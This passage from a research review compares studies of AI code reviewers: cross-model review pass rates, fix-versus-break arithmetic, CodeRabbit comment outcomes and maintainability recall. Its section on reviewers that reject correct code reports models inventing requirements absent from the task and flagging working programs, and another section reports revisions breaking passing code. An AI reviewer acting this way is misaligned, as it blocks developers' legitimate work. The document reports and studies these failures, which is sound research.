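The paper on repeated rounds also shows mistaken comments, which the coverage figures for pairs leave out. The comparison between 56.7% and 42.7% counts only the errors found.

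### What a clean test would need

A clean test would have two models each write code and each review both sets. Suppose models A and B miss these shares of the defects (the numbers are illustrative):

| | In A's code | In B's code |
|---|---|---|
| A misses | 40% | 30% |
| B misses | 30% | 20% |

Model B is the better reviewer of both models' code, and its defects are easier for both models to find. This explains why A misses more of the defects in its own code than in B's, and why a team using A to write code would benefit from having B review it. There is no evidence here that the models are especially likely to miss their own defects. On average, they miss 30% of their own and 30% of each other's. If B missed 40% of its own defects instead of 20%, the averages would be 40% and 30%, which would be evidence that models have particular trouble with their own mistakes.

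The defects would have to be real mistakes that the models made while trying to write correct code. Opus 4.6 was told to plant the errors in Song's artefacts, so they may be nothing like the ones it makes by accident. Hidden tests could confirm the functional defects, but people would have to confirm the maintainability problems.

Every reviewer would also need the same request, the same access to the repository and a similar budget, and the researchers would have to count false alarms. Running each model's reviews in both fresh and original sessions would separate the effect of context from the effect of the model. Song proposes a similar design that varies the writer, the reviewer and the context separately. The experiment that paired Claude with Codex addresses the more practical question of whether the final code is more correct.

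## Whether a review pass leaves the code more correct

A reviewer can find a real fault and still leave the program worse, because the revision may break code that worked. Running hidden tests on both the draft and the revision shows the net effect. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, having each model review its own drafts and the other's.

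### Claude and Codex in both roles

The test used 116 medium and hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which Qiu and Gill also used. The writer received a problem and returned a complete Python program. The reviewer received the problem and the program, and was told to look for bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies. It could not run code. It then returned a final program, either the original or a corrected version.

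The model reviewed its own draft with only the problem and the draft in context, so this is closer to fresh-context review than to self-review, the paper's term for it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved | Pass rate | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 | 91.4% | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 91.4% | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 96 | 82.8% | $0.38 | 118 s |
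| Codex | None | 83 | 71.6% | $0.19 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 98 | 84.5% | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Codex | Claude | 104 | 89.7% | $0.44 | 112 s |

Codex's drafts improved whether Claude or Codex reviewed them. Claude's drafts did not improve when Claude reviewed them and got worse when Codex did. The two improvements and the decline were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the decline was only barely so (p = 0.046).

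When Codex wrote the code, each net extra problem solved cost about $1.40 with Claude reviewing and $0.95 with Codex reviewing. A team free to choose its writer would have done better with Claude alone, which solved two more problems than Codex with Claude's review, at about half the cost. No pairing solved more problems than Claude alone.

The experiment also comes close to the two-by-two test needed to separate the effect of using a different reviewer from the effect of using a better one. After models reviewed their own drafts, 204 of 232 programs passed, compared with 200 of 232 after they reviewed each other's. Switching to a different reviewer therefore brought no visible benefit in itself. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more, since 210 programs passed after Claude's reviews and 194 after Codex's. On Claude's drafts, where both reviewers started from the same programs,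 12 problems passed only after Claude's review and two only after Codex's (p = 0.032). This fits Olausson and colleagues' finding that help from a stronger model improves a weaker one's repairs.

### Fixes, breaks and the break-even point

A pass rate combines two effects. A fix turns a failing draft into a passing one, and a break does the reverse.

| Reviewer and drafts | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Net change |
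|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Codex's drafts | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | +21 |
| Codex on Codex's drafts | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | +15 |
| Claude on Claude's drafts | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 0 |
| Codex on Claude's drafts | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | −10 |

Let `s` be the share of drafts that already pass, `f` the share of failing drafts that the review fixes, and `b` the share of passing drafts that it breaks. Then:

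`net gain = (1 − s)·f − s·b`

When Claude reviews Codex's drafts, the net change is 0.284 × 0.788 − 0.716 × 0.060 = 0.181, a gain of 18.1 percentage points. When Codex reviews Claude's drafts, it is 0.086 × 0.300 − 0.914 × 0.123 = −0.086, a loss of 8.6 points.

Review breaks even when the two terms are equal, so that `(1 − s)·f = s·b`. Solving for `s` gives:

`s = f / (f + b)`

If reviews fixed failing drafts and broke passing ones at the rates Claude's reviews of Codex's drafts did, they would raise the pass rate as long as fewer than 92.9% of drafts already passed. At the rates for Codex's reviews of Claude's drafts, that threshold would be 71.0%, far below the 91.4% of Claude's drafts that passed before review.

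Review helps less as the writer improves, because there are fewer failing drafts to fix and more passing ones to break. If `f` and `b` stay the same, each percentage point added to the writer's pass rate lowers the net gain by `f + b` points. The table applies Claude's rates from reviewing Codex's drafts to writers with different pass rates.

| Drafts that already pass | Points gained from fixes | Points lost to breaks | Net gain |
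|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39.4 | 3.0 | +36.4 |
| 71.6% | 22.4 | 4.3 | +18.1 |
| 90% | 7.9 | 5.4 | +2.5 |
| 95% | 3.9 | 5.7 | −1.8 |

When 95% of drafts already pass, a reviewer that fixes every failing draft still does net harm if it breaks more than one in 19 of the passing drafts. When 99% pass, the limit is one in 99.

In practice, `f` and `b` will also change with the writer. A good writer's remaining failures are probably harder to fix, which may be why Claude fixed 79% of Codex's failing drafts but only 30% of its own. The 30% is only 3 of 10 drafts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Claude also broke a smaller share of its own passing drafts than of Codex's. A team should therefore measure both rates on its own writer's changes before relying on a break-even point calculated from another writer's.

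### Whether the reviewer repaired the draft or started again

The reviewer always returned a whole program, so it could have ignored the draft and solved the problem itself. If Claude had done that with every Codex draft, its pass rate should have been close to the 91.4% it achieved alone, and it was 89.7%. The result therefore doesn't show that reading Codex's drafts helped Claude, and a developer who adds Claude as a reviewer may be paying for Codex's draft and then for a separate solution from Claude.

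Codex's improvement on its own drafts is harder to explain by starting again, since a fresh Codex attempt would pass only about 71.6% of the time. Having a draft to work from may have helped.

The review pass may also have corrected errors that had little to do with programming. In one of Claude's 26 fixes, the only change Xiang and colleagues describe is the removal of code fences, the marks that set off code in a chat reply, which had prevented the grader from reading the program. A short script could do the same. The paper doesn't report how many of Codex's 33 failures were of this kind, so the gain from reviewing the code itself could be smaller than the reported gain.

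Xiang and colleagues suggest, from individual cases, that reviewers help when they make small repairs and do harm when they rewrite. In one case where review broke correct code, Codex replaced Claude's working method for finding the median of a moving window with one that failed. But they did not count rewrites, and their cases don't fit the pattern neatly. Their example of Claude making a small repair appears in their own list of cases as Codex repairing its own draft. In one of its three fixes to Claude's drafts, Codex replaced the whole approach.

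One proposal is to ask the reviewer to decide whether a change is needed before it writes any code. This is sensible, though the people who proposed it haven't tested it. Review bots already separate commenting on code from changing it, so the AI that wrote the code or a developer can reject a bad comment before it leads to a harmful change.

The results come from one pair of models, one set of prompts and self-contained contest problems. They also cover only problems on which all six arrangements produced a valid program, so they leave out timeouts and other failures to finish.

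### Reviewers that reject correct code

Codex's 13 breaks may be partly due to overcorrection, a reviewer's tendency to find fault with correct code. Jin and Chen (2026) measured this tendency in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* by showing models a task description and a program and asking whether the program met the requirement. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and a similar set called QuixBugs. Each task had one correct program and one buggy one, and the models could not run either.

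The researchers used three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, another asked for an answer and an explanation, and the longest also asked for a corrected program if the answer was no. The table gives the share of correct programs that three of the five models rejected.

| Model and exercises | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
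| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |

The longest prompt led to more false rejections than the shortest in all six rows, with a large increase for GPT-4o and modest ones for the others. Asking only for an explanation had mixed results, so a more detailed prompt doesn't always make a reviewer harsher. Asking for a fix seems to increase false rejections more consistently, perhaps because it implies that there is something to fix.

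Stricter reviewers missed fewer bugs but rejected more correct programs. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o accepted 19 of the buggy MBPP programs and rejected 184 correct ones. It accepted no buggy programs when asked for an explanation, and it rejected 451 correct ones with the longest prompt.

This trade-off gets worse as the code under review improves, for the same reason as in the break-even calculation. Suppose that 90 of 100 drafts are correct and the reviewer performs as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on HumanEval with the longest prompt, rejecting 36.0% of correct programs and 99.4% of buggy ones. It would reject about 32 correct drafts and 10 buggy ones, so about three in four rejections would be wrong.

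Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given for 4,190 rejections of correct code. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would expose the error. In another 14.1%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the task, and in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as `<` where `<=` belonged. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

A reviewer might raise the same objections to a corrected version of the discount change, insisting that `<=` lets customers use a code one day too long or rejecting the function for not checking whether the total is negative. Jin and Chen suggest requiring the reviewer to cite the exact part of the requirement that the code violates and to give an input that produces the wrong result. A reviewer could not honestly do this for `<=`, because the request was that codes must work up to and including their expiry date.

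A reviewer can also be right to reject a program but misdiagnose the bug. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation matched the visible symptom in at least 92% of cases but the type of bug in only 58% to 75%, depending on the exercises. GPT-4o judged the matches. A writer who trusts a wrong diagnosis may edit the wrong part of the program.

The exact rates deserve caution. Many exercises leave details open, so a model may have had a reasonable objection to a program that the benchmark counts as correct. The rates also varied between runs. With the longest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36.0% of the correct HumanEval programs at first and 46.0% in a later part of the same study. The setup also made false alarms more likely, since half the programs were correct and the reviewer couldn't test its suspicions.

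### What a second search for bugs adds

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, tested whether telling a reviewer to look again helps it find defects it missed in real pull requests. They started from known bugs in SWE-bench, traced the faulty lines back to the pull requests that introduced them, and kept the bugs that a careful reviewer could plausibly have caught at the time. They ran the test on 174 of these bugs, which had been checked manually.

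One reviewer read the diff and description once. The other did the same, then looked for bugs it had missed and revised its earlier comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified every comment as a report of the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise (a wrong, irrelevant or insignificant comment).

| Model | Review | Recall of known bugs | Comments that were noise | Useful comments per noisy one |
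|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Single reading | 27.0% | 16.4% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | With second search | 32.8% | 33.9% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini | Single reading | 18.4% | 25.7% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | With second search | 27.6% | 52.3% | 0.91 |

The second search helped GPT-5.2 find about ten more known bugs but added about 160 noisy comments. It helped GPT-5-mini find about 16 more bugs but added about 550 noisy comments. These counts are estimates based on the percentages. GPT-5.2 also made fewer comments in total after the second search, even though more of them were noise, so it made fewer valid suggestions.

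This benchmark measures comments rather than finished code, and a noisy comment harms a program only if someone acts on it. An agent that acts on every comment would be at much greater risk than a developer who ignores most of them. A second search makes most sense where a missed bug would be expensive, as in payment code, and someone has time to check each finding.

Recall remained low even with the extra search. It was similarly low in *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), where eight frontier models given only the diff found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had flagged. CR-Bench lists only one bug per pull request, so a reviewer that found a different real bug got credit for a valid suggestion but not for recall. A single model judged how each finding should be classified.

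### Second passes on real repositories

The available results show that review has a much smaller effect on fixes for issues in large projects than on contest problems. A capable reviewer can solve a whole contest problem again from its description, but fixing an issue in a large project requires knowledge of the existing code.

In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 review its own patches for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The model could not run tests, but followed instructions the researchers had developed for formal verification, which told it to examine its assumptions and trace how the code would execute. The review fixed eight failing patches and broke two passing ones, raising the number that passed the benchmark's tests from 407 to 413.

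Before the review, 81.4% of patches passed (`s`). The review fixed 8.6% of the failing patches (`f`) and broke 0.5% of the passing ones (`b`). The net gain was 1.2 percentage points, from eight patches fixed and two broken, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The study didn't include an ordinary review for comparison, so its results can't separate the effect of the special instructions from that of a second look.

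A smaller study in the same paper did include an ordinary review. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 33 of 44 selected issues with its first patches. The total was 32 after an ordinary review and 33 after a review with the special instructions. The ordinary review took an average of ten minutes and nearly 46,000 output tokens per issue. These results give no reason to expect a benefit, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest one.

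The benchmark's tests may miss some improvements. Review changed 86 of the 405 GPT-5.5 patches that passed the tests both before and after it, and Zhai and colleagues labelled the original versions of 60 of these as possibly faulty. They ran new checks on nine of the 60 and confirmed that six departed from what the issue or documentation required. Most of the other labels are based on reading the code. The review may therefore have helped more than the six-patch gain suggests, but nobody counted how many faults it introduced that the tests miss.

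Review broke two patches. In Sphinx, a documentation tool, the revised patch removed formatting that had been part of the original fix. In SymPy, a mathematics library, the revised patch read a variable that had no value yet. Both revised patches still passed every listed test for behaviour that had worked before the fix. Only tests for the requested changes exposed the mistakes.

Qiu and Gill's Adversarial Review achieved a larger gain, 3.6 points, on the same 500 issues with an older model, but it used several agents, reviewed the plan as well as the patch, and could run code.

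### When the reviewer can run code

OpenAI says that access to the repository and the ability to run code improved the recall and precision of its own reviewer, which it trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Independent evidence suggests that the benefit depends heavily on what the reviewer runs.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve real issues, and 101 of the attempts failed the official tests. Most of the failures left out something the issue required. One issue required the web framework Django to reject any value other than `True` or `False` for a certain setting. GPT-5.4 added a check that the value was in `(True, False)` and wrote a test for it. But `1` equals `True` in Python, so the check still accepted `1`. The diff looks right to anyone who doesn't think of that case, but running the code with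 `1` exposes the fault immediately.

Six other models, all earlier or smaller than GPT-5.4, then decided whether to accept each patch. In a held-out set of 122 patches, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective ones but also 62% of the acceptable ones when given an organised summary of the requirements, the changes and possible omissions. When it also received the results of the official tests, it judged all 122 correctly.

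The official tests had defined which patches were correct, so GPT-4.1 was reading the answer from a report that a team reviewing new code wouldn't have. Test results also don't help much if the reviewer lets speculation override them. Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the acceptable patches even though it had the official results, along with a list of unchecked warnings.

To find out what a real team could achieve, Guo and colleagues built a procedure that didn't use the official tests:

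1. Reject the attempt if it changed no code.
2. Reject it if an automatic check finds an error that the patch caused.
3. Have a model write a test for the issue, and discard the test unless it fails on the original code because the requested behaviour is missing.
4. Run the test on the patched code. Accept the patch if the test passes and reject it if the test fails.
5. If none of this settles the matter, ask Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to accept, reject or abstain.

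On 121 held-out attempts, the procedure caught 76% of the defective patches but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. The rates were similar on 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 80% and 67%. Most cases reached the small model, which made 19 of the 21 false rejections among the 121 attempts. A stronger reviewer might have handled those cases better, but GPT-4.1's results with the organised summaries suggest that a stronger reviewer alone wouldn't be enough.

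The generated tests were right in 82% of the cases where they led to a rejection but only 30% of those where they led to an acceptance. About 30% of the attempts that changed any code were acceptable to begin with, so a passing test gave almost no information about whether a patch was correct. A failing test was more useful but not decisive, since it raised the chance that a patch was defective from about 70% to 82%. The 82% and 30% figures are rough because only about 20 patches got a verdict from a generated test.

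Jin and Chen had more success reducing the false rejections in their study. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, they overturned the rejection. Averaged over the five models, false rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while most models accepted slightly more buggy programs. But the procedure used the benchmark's own tests alongside generated ones, so it had much the same advantage as the earlier studies that Huang and colleagues criticized for using an answer key.

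Running code also leaves some problems unsolved. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) compared coding agents with and without permission to execute code while fixing bugs. Among the commercial agents, permission made almost no difference to whether they found the right file, and the output from running code often wasn't enough for an agent to correct a mistaken fix. These agents were fixing bugs rather than reviewing code, but a reviewer that has to explain a failing test faces a similar task.

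## Whether machine review catches maintainability problems

Evidence on whether a review pass removes maintainability problems has to come from people, because code with a duplicated helper or a misleading name passes tests as easily as clean code. Researchers have studied how developers respond when a bot flags such a problem, and how often machine reviewers flag the same problems as human reviewers.

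### How developers answer CodeRabbit

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 31,073 comments by the review bot CodeRabbit that developers had replied to. The bot posted them on 239 public projects between September 2023 and September 2025. The researchers sorted 297 of the comments by hand and had GPT-5.1 label the rest. Agreement between its labels and theirs, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.74 for the developers' responses and 0.78 for the types of comment.

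Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, typically by replying that they had fixed the problem or opened an issue for it. They rejected 56.3%, and the other 7.3% started a discussion among people. Of all the comments, 75.9% were about functional matters and 24.1% about maintainability, roughly the reverse of human review, where researchers have found that 75% are about maintainability.

The table shows what happened to each type. Comments that started a discussion make up the remainder of each row.

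| Type of comment | Comments | Accepted | Rejected as invalid | Rejected as unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functional | 23,581 | 36.5% | 35.1% | 21.1% |
| All maintainability | 7,492 | 35.8% | 25.1% | 31.6% |
| Different approach | 3,619 | 32.0% | 24.6% | 34.7% |
| Organisation of code | 2,383 | 38.7% | 23.5% | 30.7% |
| Documentation | 1,430 | 39.9% | 28.7% | 25.8% |

Developers accepted functional and maintainability comments at almost the same rate but rejected them for different reasons. An "invalid" comment was a false alarm, repeated something already dealt with, or fell outside the purpose of the pull request. An "unwanted" comment made a reasonable point that the developer chose not to act on. In one case, CodeRabbit suggested adding error handling around a call that might fail, and the developer replied that they had left it out on purpose because the code was a prototype.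 In another, it suggested condensing a long list of test assertions into a loop, and the developer replied that the list was readable as it was.

Measured by the share of comments that developers did not call invalid, CodeRabbit was more precise on maintainability (about 75%) than on functional matters (about 65%). The true figure for maintainability may be a little higher, because a suggestion can be correct even if it is outside the scope of the pull request. But developers' replies are an imperfect guide to who was right. For example, "fine for now" is a sensible reply about a prototype unless the prototype goes into production the next month.

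Across all types, false alarms accounted for 43.3% of rejections, deliberate trade-offs for 23.7% and personal preference for 18.3%. Lin and colleagues attributed 43.4% of the false alarms to CodeRabbit misreading the code under review, 43.0% to it misunderstanding how the wider system was meant to work, and only 10.3% to it not seeing code in another file. These figures cover only mistaken comments, however, and a reviewer that can't see another file is more likely to miss duplication than to make a mistaken comment about it.

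Maintainability comments also became less common over the two years. The share of functional comments rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month, while the share about the organisation of code, the category closest to the duplicated helper, fell by about 0.5 points a month.

### The comments that nobody answered

CodeRabbit started 332,693 threads on specific lines in these projects, and developers replied to about 9% of them. The 36.4% acceptance rate covers only the comments that developers answered. The rate for all comments could be anywhere from 3.4%, if developers ignored every comment they didn't answer, to 94%, if they fixed all of those without replying. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone aren't enough to narrow the range.

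Developers have more reason to reply when they disagree. They can accept a suggestion by committing the change, but they may need to explain a rejection to colleagues, or to the bot, which can store corrections for later reviews. Developers also often agree without replying. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that 24.5% of conversations that AI reviewers opened on human-written code led straight to a related code change, with no reply from a person. This would make rejections too common in the sample, although developers who find a comment worthless may not reply either.

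The selection probably affects the mix of comment types too, because a developer is more likely to answer a warning about an infinite loop than a remark about a variable name. GPT-5.1 labelled only five of the 31,073 comments as about naming, eight as about layout and eight as about tests. CodeRabbit may rarely comment on these things, developers may settle them without replying, or GPT-5.1 may have put such comments in other categories. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the high acceptance rates for the three categories (60% to 87.5%) are based on too few comments to be reliable.

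Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a bot could withhold them. The best model had a precision of 68% and a recall of 87%, for an F1 of 0.76. That is only slightly higher than the 0.72 a bot would score by withholding every comment, if developers rejected 56.3% of the test comments, as they did in the full data. At the same rejection rate, the model would also withhold about half of the comments that developers accepted or discussed.

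Such a filter is particularly risky for maintainability, where more than half of the rejected suggestions were reasonable but not what the developer wanted. A model trained on those rejections could learn not to flag the shortcuts a team usually takes.

### Adopted suggestions and the size of the code

Zhong and colleagues compared AI reviewers with human reviewers, using 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects from 2022 to November 2025. AI reviewers opened 155,397 of those conversations.

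In 113,684 conversations, the reviewer suggested replacement code that the author could apply directly. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if the pull request was merged and the final code was closer to the suggestion than to the original. By this measure, developers adopted 56.5% of people's suggestions and 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions.

| Type of suggestion | People's suggestions | Adopted | AI reviewers' suggestions | Adopted |
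|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code improvement | 20,166 | 59.2% | 53,501 | 16.8% |
| Defects | 616 | 53.7% | 33,019 | 16.7% |

As in the CodeRabbit data, the type of problem made almost no difference to how often developers acted on a machine's advice. So in two studies with different measures, developers treated bots' maintainability comments as no less worthwhile than their bug reports. The source of the advice made a larger difference, and developers were about three and a half times as likely to adopt a suggested improvement from a person as from a machine.

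Some of that gap has little to do with quality. AI reviewers attached replacement code to 56.6% of the conversations they opened, while human reviewers did so in 20.8% of theirs, so people may have written out a fix mainly when it was small or they were sure of it. A human reviewer can also refuse to approve the pull request until the author makes the change. The measure also doesn't count comments that lead to a different fix. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a response. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in another 24.0% the developer solved the problem another way.

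The researchers applied 8,985 adopted suggestions one at a time and measured the file before and after each. Of the 111 metrics they calculated, nine differed significantly between suggestions from people and those from AI reviewers. Most of the nine were versions of cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a piece of code and rises by one with each added `if`.

| Average change per adopted suggestion | People | AI reviewers |
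|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +0.087 | +0.241 |
| Executable statements | +0.033 | +0.093 |
| Functions | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | −0.063 | +0.044 |
| Average cyclomatic complexity | −0.006 | +0.007 |

The differences between AI and human reviewers' suggestions are statistically reliable but very small. For every 1,000 suggestions that developers adopted, those from AI reviewers added about 240 lines of code, compared with 80 to 90 for those from people. Few teams would notice 240 extra lines in a large codebase. The AI suggestions also added about 40 paths through the code per 1,000 adopted, whereas people's removed about 60. By contrast, adopted suggestions from one bot, Greptile, removed almost one path each on average.

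Larger code is not always worse. Adding a missing check for invalid input fixes a real fault, but it also adds a line and a branch. Defects were the subject of 38% of AI reviewers' suggestions, compared with 2% of people's, and fixing a defect often means adding code, while tidying often means removing it. The table pools all types of suggestion, so some of the difference may come from what the two groups were trying to fix. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that projects, languages and pull request sizes could also have differed between the groups.

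The discount change shows that these metrics are a poor guide to whether a suggestion was good. Changing `<` to `<=` corrects the price customers pay but leaves the number of lines, functions and paths unchanged. Adding a check for a missing discount code would raise the line count and the complexity by the same amount whether or not the code could ever be missing. Replacing `_round_to_cents` with `to_cents` would remove a function and so lower the metrics slightly. But the metrics are calculated one file at a time, so they couldn't show that the shop had two copies of its rounding rule.

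### Why the two studies disagree about what bots comment on

Lin and colleagues found that functional comments outnumbered maintainability comments by three to one. Zhong and colleagues found that code improvement was the most common type of comment for six of the seven bots they examined separately, making up 49% to 62% of comments. The exception was Cursor's bot, which commented almost exclusively on defects. Overall, defects made up about 40% of AI reviewers' comments. CodeRabbit is one of the six, so the disagreement can't come from studying different bots.

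Part of the difference comes from the categories each study used. Zhong and colleagues used the scheme that Bacchelli and Bird developed at Microsoft, in which "code improvement" covers anything that makes code clearer or better structured without fixing a defect. Lin and colleagues used 13 narrower categories and counted six of them as functional, including missing checks on input values. The request for error handling in the prototype could count as either a code improvement or a functional issue. CodeRabbit labelled it a "refactor suggestion", but a function that mishandles a failed call arguably has a functional defect.

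Comments about checking values made up 17.7% of Lin and colleagues' data. Counting them all as maintainability comments would lower the functional share from 75.9% to 58.2%, still well above 40%.

The way each team chose its comments could explain the rest of the difference. Zhong and colleagues included the first comment of every conversation, whether or not anyone replied, while Lin and colleagues kept only comments with replies. If 40% of CodeRabbit's comments are functional, developers would have to reply to those nearly five times as often as to maintainability comments for functional comments to make up 75.9% of those with replies. If the value checks are moved to the other category, the ratio falls to about two, which is believable.

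The dates of the reviews don't help explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues counted a bot's reviews only after its maker announced that the bot could plan its work and use tools, so their data lean towards later reviews, when CodeRabbit's functional share was higher. The two teams also used different models to assign labels (GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1). Applying both sets of categories to the same comments would settle how much each factor matters, but nobody has done this.

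CodeRabbit probably posts many maintainability comments, many of which developers handle without replying. Counting comments can't show how many problems a bot misses, so researchers compare its comments with what human reviewers said about the same code.

### How often a model raises the same points as a person

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compares ChatGPT-4 Turbo's reviews with 447 comments in which human reviewers had asked for an improvement. The comments came from 179 merged pull requests to Java and Python projects. The researchers gave the model each file that the reviewers had commented on, along with its diff, and asked for a list of issues. They then checked by hand whether the model's list included the reviewers' points.

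The model matched 45 of the 447 comments (10%), or 103 (23%) counting those where it found the right place but was vague or proposed a different fix. On the 266 comments that asked for refactoring, which here included changes for readability and performance, it matched 8%. It did badly at both maintainability and finding bugs, and the researchers saw no real difference between kinds of problem, so this experiment gives no reason to think that it was worse at maintainability.

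ChatGPT missed some problems that could be caught without knowledge of the wider project. In Flink, a data-processing system, a developer had changed a constant from a `Time` to a `Duration`, and the reviewer asked for "time" to be changed to "duration" in the constant's name. ChatGPT did not mention it. Its reviews also matched none of the seven requests to rename a method. When the researchers asked it only whether the function names were appropriate, it answered "ok" every time, even for the methods that reviewers had wanted to rename. A checklist item telling the model to check names would therefore not have helped here.

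ChatGPT also wrote 1,290 comments, 1,189 of which matched nothing a person had said. Crupi and colleagues inspected 292 of these and felt able to judge 269. They considered 43% meaningful, 25% not meaningful, and 32% generic, such as requests to double-check a change. One of the meaningful comments identified a plain copying mistake that the human reviewer had missed in Certbot, a tool for managing website certificates. The code was supposed to shorten two long strings but stored the second under the name of the first.

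So a low match rate doesn't mean that the model found nothing. It is also unclear how low 10% is, because the researchers had no second group of people to review the same changes. Reviewers disagree a good deal about what is worth raising (METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once merged). Two people reading the same diff might match only a minority of each other's comments. A fair test of whether a model can stand in for a colleague would compare the model's match rate with the rate between two human reviewers.

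More context made the results worse. When the researchers added the pull request's description, all the changed files, and the files they imported, the match rate fell from 10% to 4%. A person had found something to improve in every pull request, but ChatGPT approved 56% of them without comment, up from 4% with less context. The model dates from 2023, and newer ones handle long inputs far better.

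### Recall by type of problem

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with newer models, provides evidence that machine reviewers are weaker on maintainability. It uses 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. In half of them, the discussion and later commits showed that review had led to specific changes, which became the answer key. The other half had needed no changes. The researchers excluded pull requests in which people had asked only for changes to formatting or documentation. Of the remaining changes, 31.8% were functional and the rest concerned maintainability.

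The best tool tested was PR-Review, which gives a model the combined diff and carefully written instructions. The table shows its average results for the main types of change.

| Type of change | Recall | Precision | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 54.6% | 17.3% | 0.35 |
| Handling of variables and resources | 53.5% | 15.9% | 0.10 |
| Missing checks | 39.7% | 13.4% | 0.12 |
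| Different approach, or added tests | 19.2% | 12.7% | 0.37 |
| Names and code comments | 13.0% | 15.9% | 0.17 |
| Moving or removing code | 12.6% | 24.9% | 0.05 |

PR-Review found more than half of the logic problems that people had raised, but only about one in eight cases where code needed moving or removing. The gap remained with GPT-5, the strongest model tested, which found 65.0% of the functional problems and 35.9% of all problems. These figures imply that it found roughly 22% of the maintainability problems.

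The tool seems to miss problems of approach and misplaced code for different reasons. It did check the approach, commenting on it about as often as on logic, but its proposals rarely matched the ones people had made. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to taste. One reviewer may insist on a different implementation where another would accept the existing one, and no tool can predict which reviewer a pull request will get. The tool rarely suggested moving or removing code, but when it did, it was right more often than on logic. This suggests that it doesn't search for misplaced or redundant code, which is easier to fix than a difference in taste.

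PR-Review reads only the diff, which would explain why it did not report redundant code. Zeng and colleagues also built an agent that could explore the whole repository, but exploring helped only one of the two models they tried. Compared with reading the diff under a simple prompt, it raised the overall recall of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 14.3% to 22.7% and lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 21.3% to 19.1%. On functional problems alone, recall rose from 16.0% to 30.9% with Claude and fell from 26.9% to 25.8% with Gemini. Zeng and colleagues do not report the agent's results for each kind of maintainability problem, so exploring may have helped it find redundant code.

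Running the review several times helped more. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4% when it reviewed each pull request ten times and merged its own reports. Again, there is no separate figure for redundant code. If the model never searches for existing helpers, repeating the review won't help it notice that new code duplicates one.

The precision figures are probably too low, because a sensible restructuring counts as a false alarm if no human reviewer had suggested it. The low recall is harder to attribute to the scoring, because the answer key lists changes that people made during review. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

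Newer models have done no better when the reviewer has nothing to run. In a study by Yang and colleagues, three reviewing agents recovered less than 4% of the concerns in reviews of instruction files. Yang and colleagues also compared the concerns that people and AI reviewers had raised about such files in practice. Completeness and factual correctness made up 24.6% of people's concerns and 5.4% of AI reviewers', while surface structure made up 2.8% of people's and 19.0% of AI reviewers'. The AI reviewers almost never objected that a rule was unnecessary or out of date.

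Instruction files are not code, and the scoring was strict because a judge had to find a passage in the agent's review that raised the same concern in the same direction. But "do we need this rule?" is close to the question a reviewer should ask about a new helper function. Both the rule and the function can be well written and internally consistent but still not belong there.

### What a reviewer needs to see to catch the duplicated helper

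Nothing in the diff for the discount change makes `_round_to_cents` look suspicious. The function is short, clearly named and correct. To object to it, a reviewer has to know or find out that `to_cents` exists, that it does the same job, and that the shop wants a single rounding rule.

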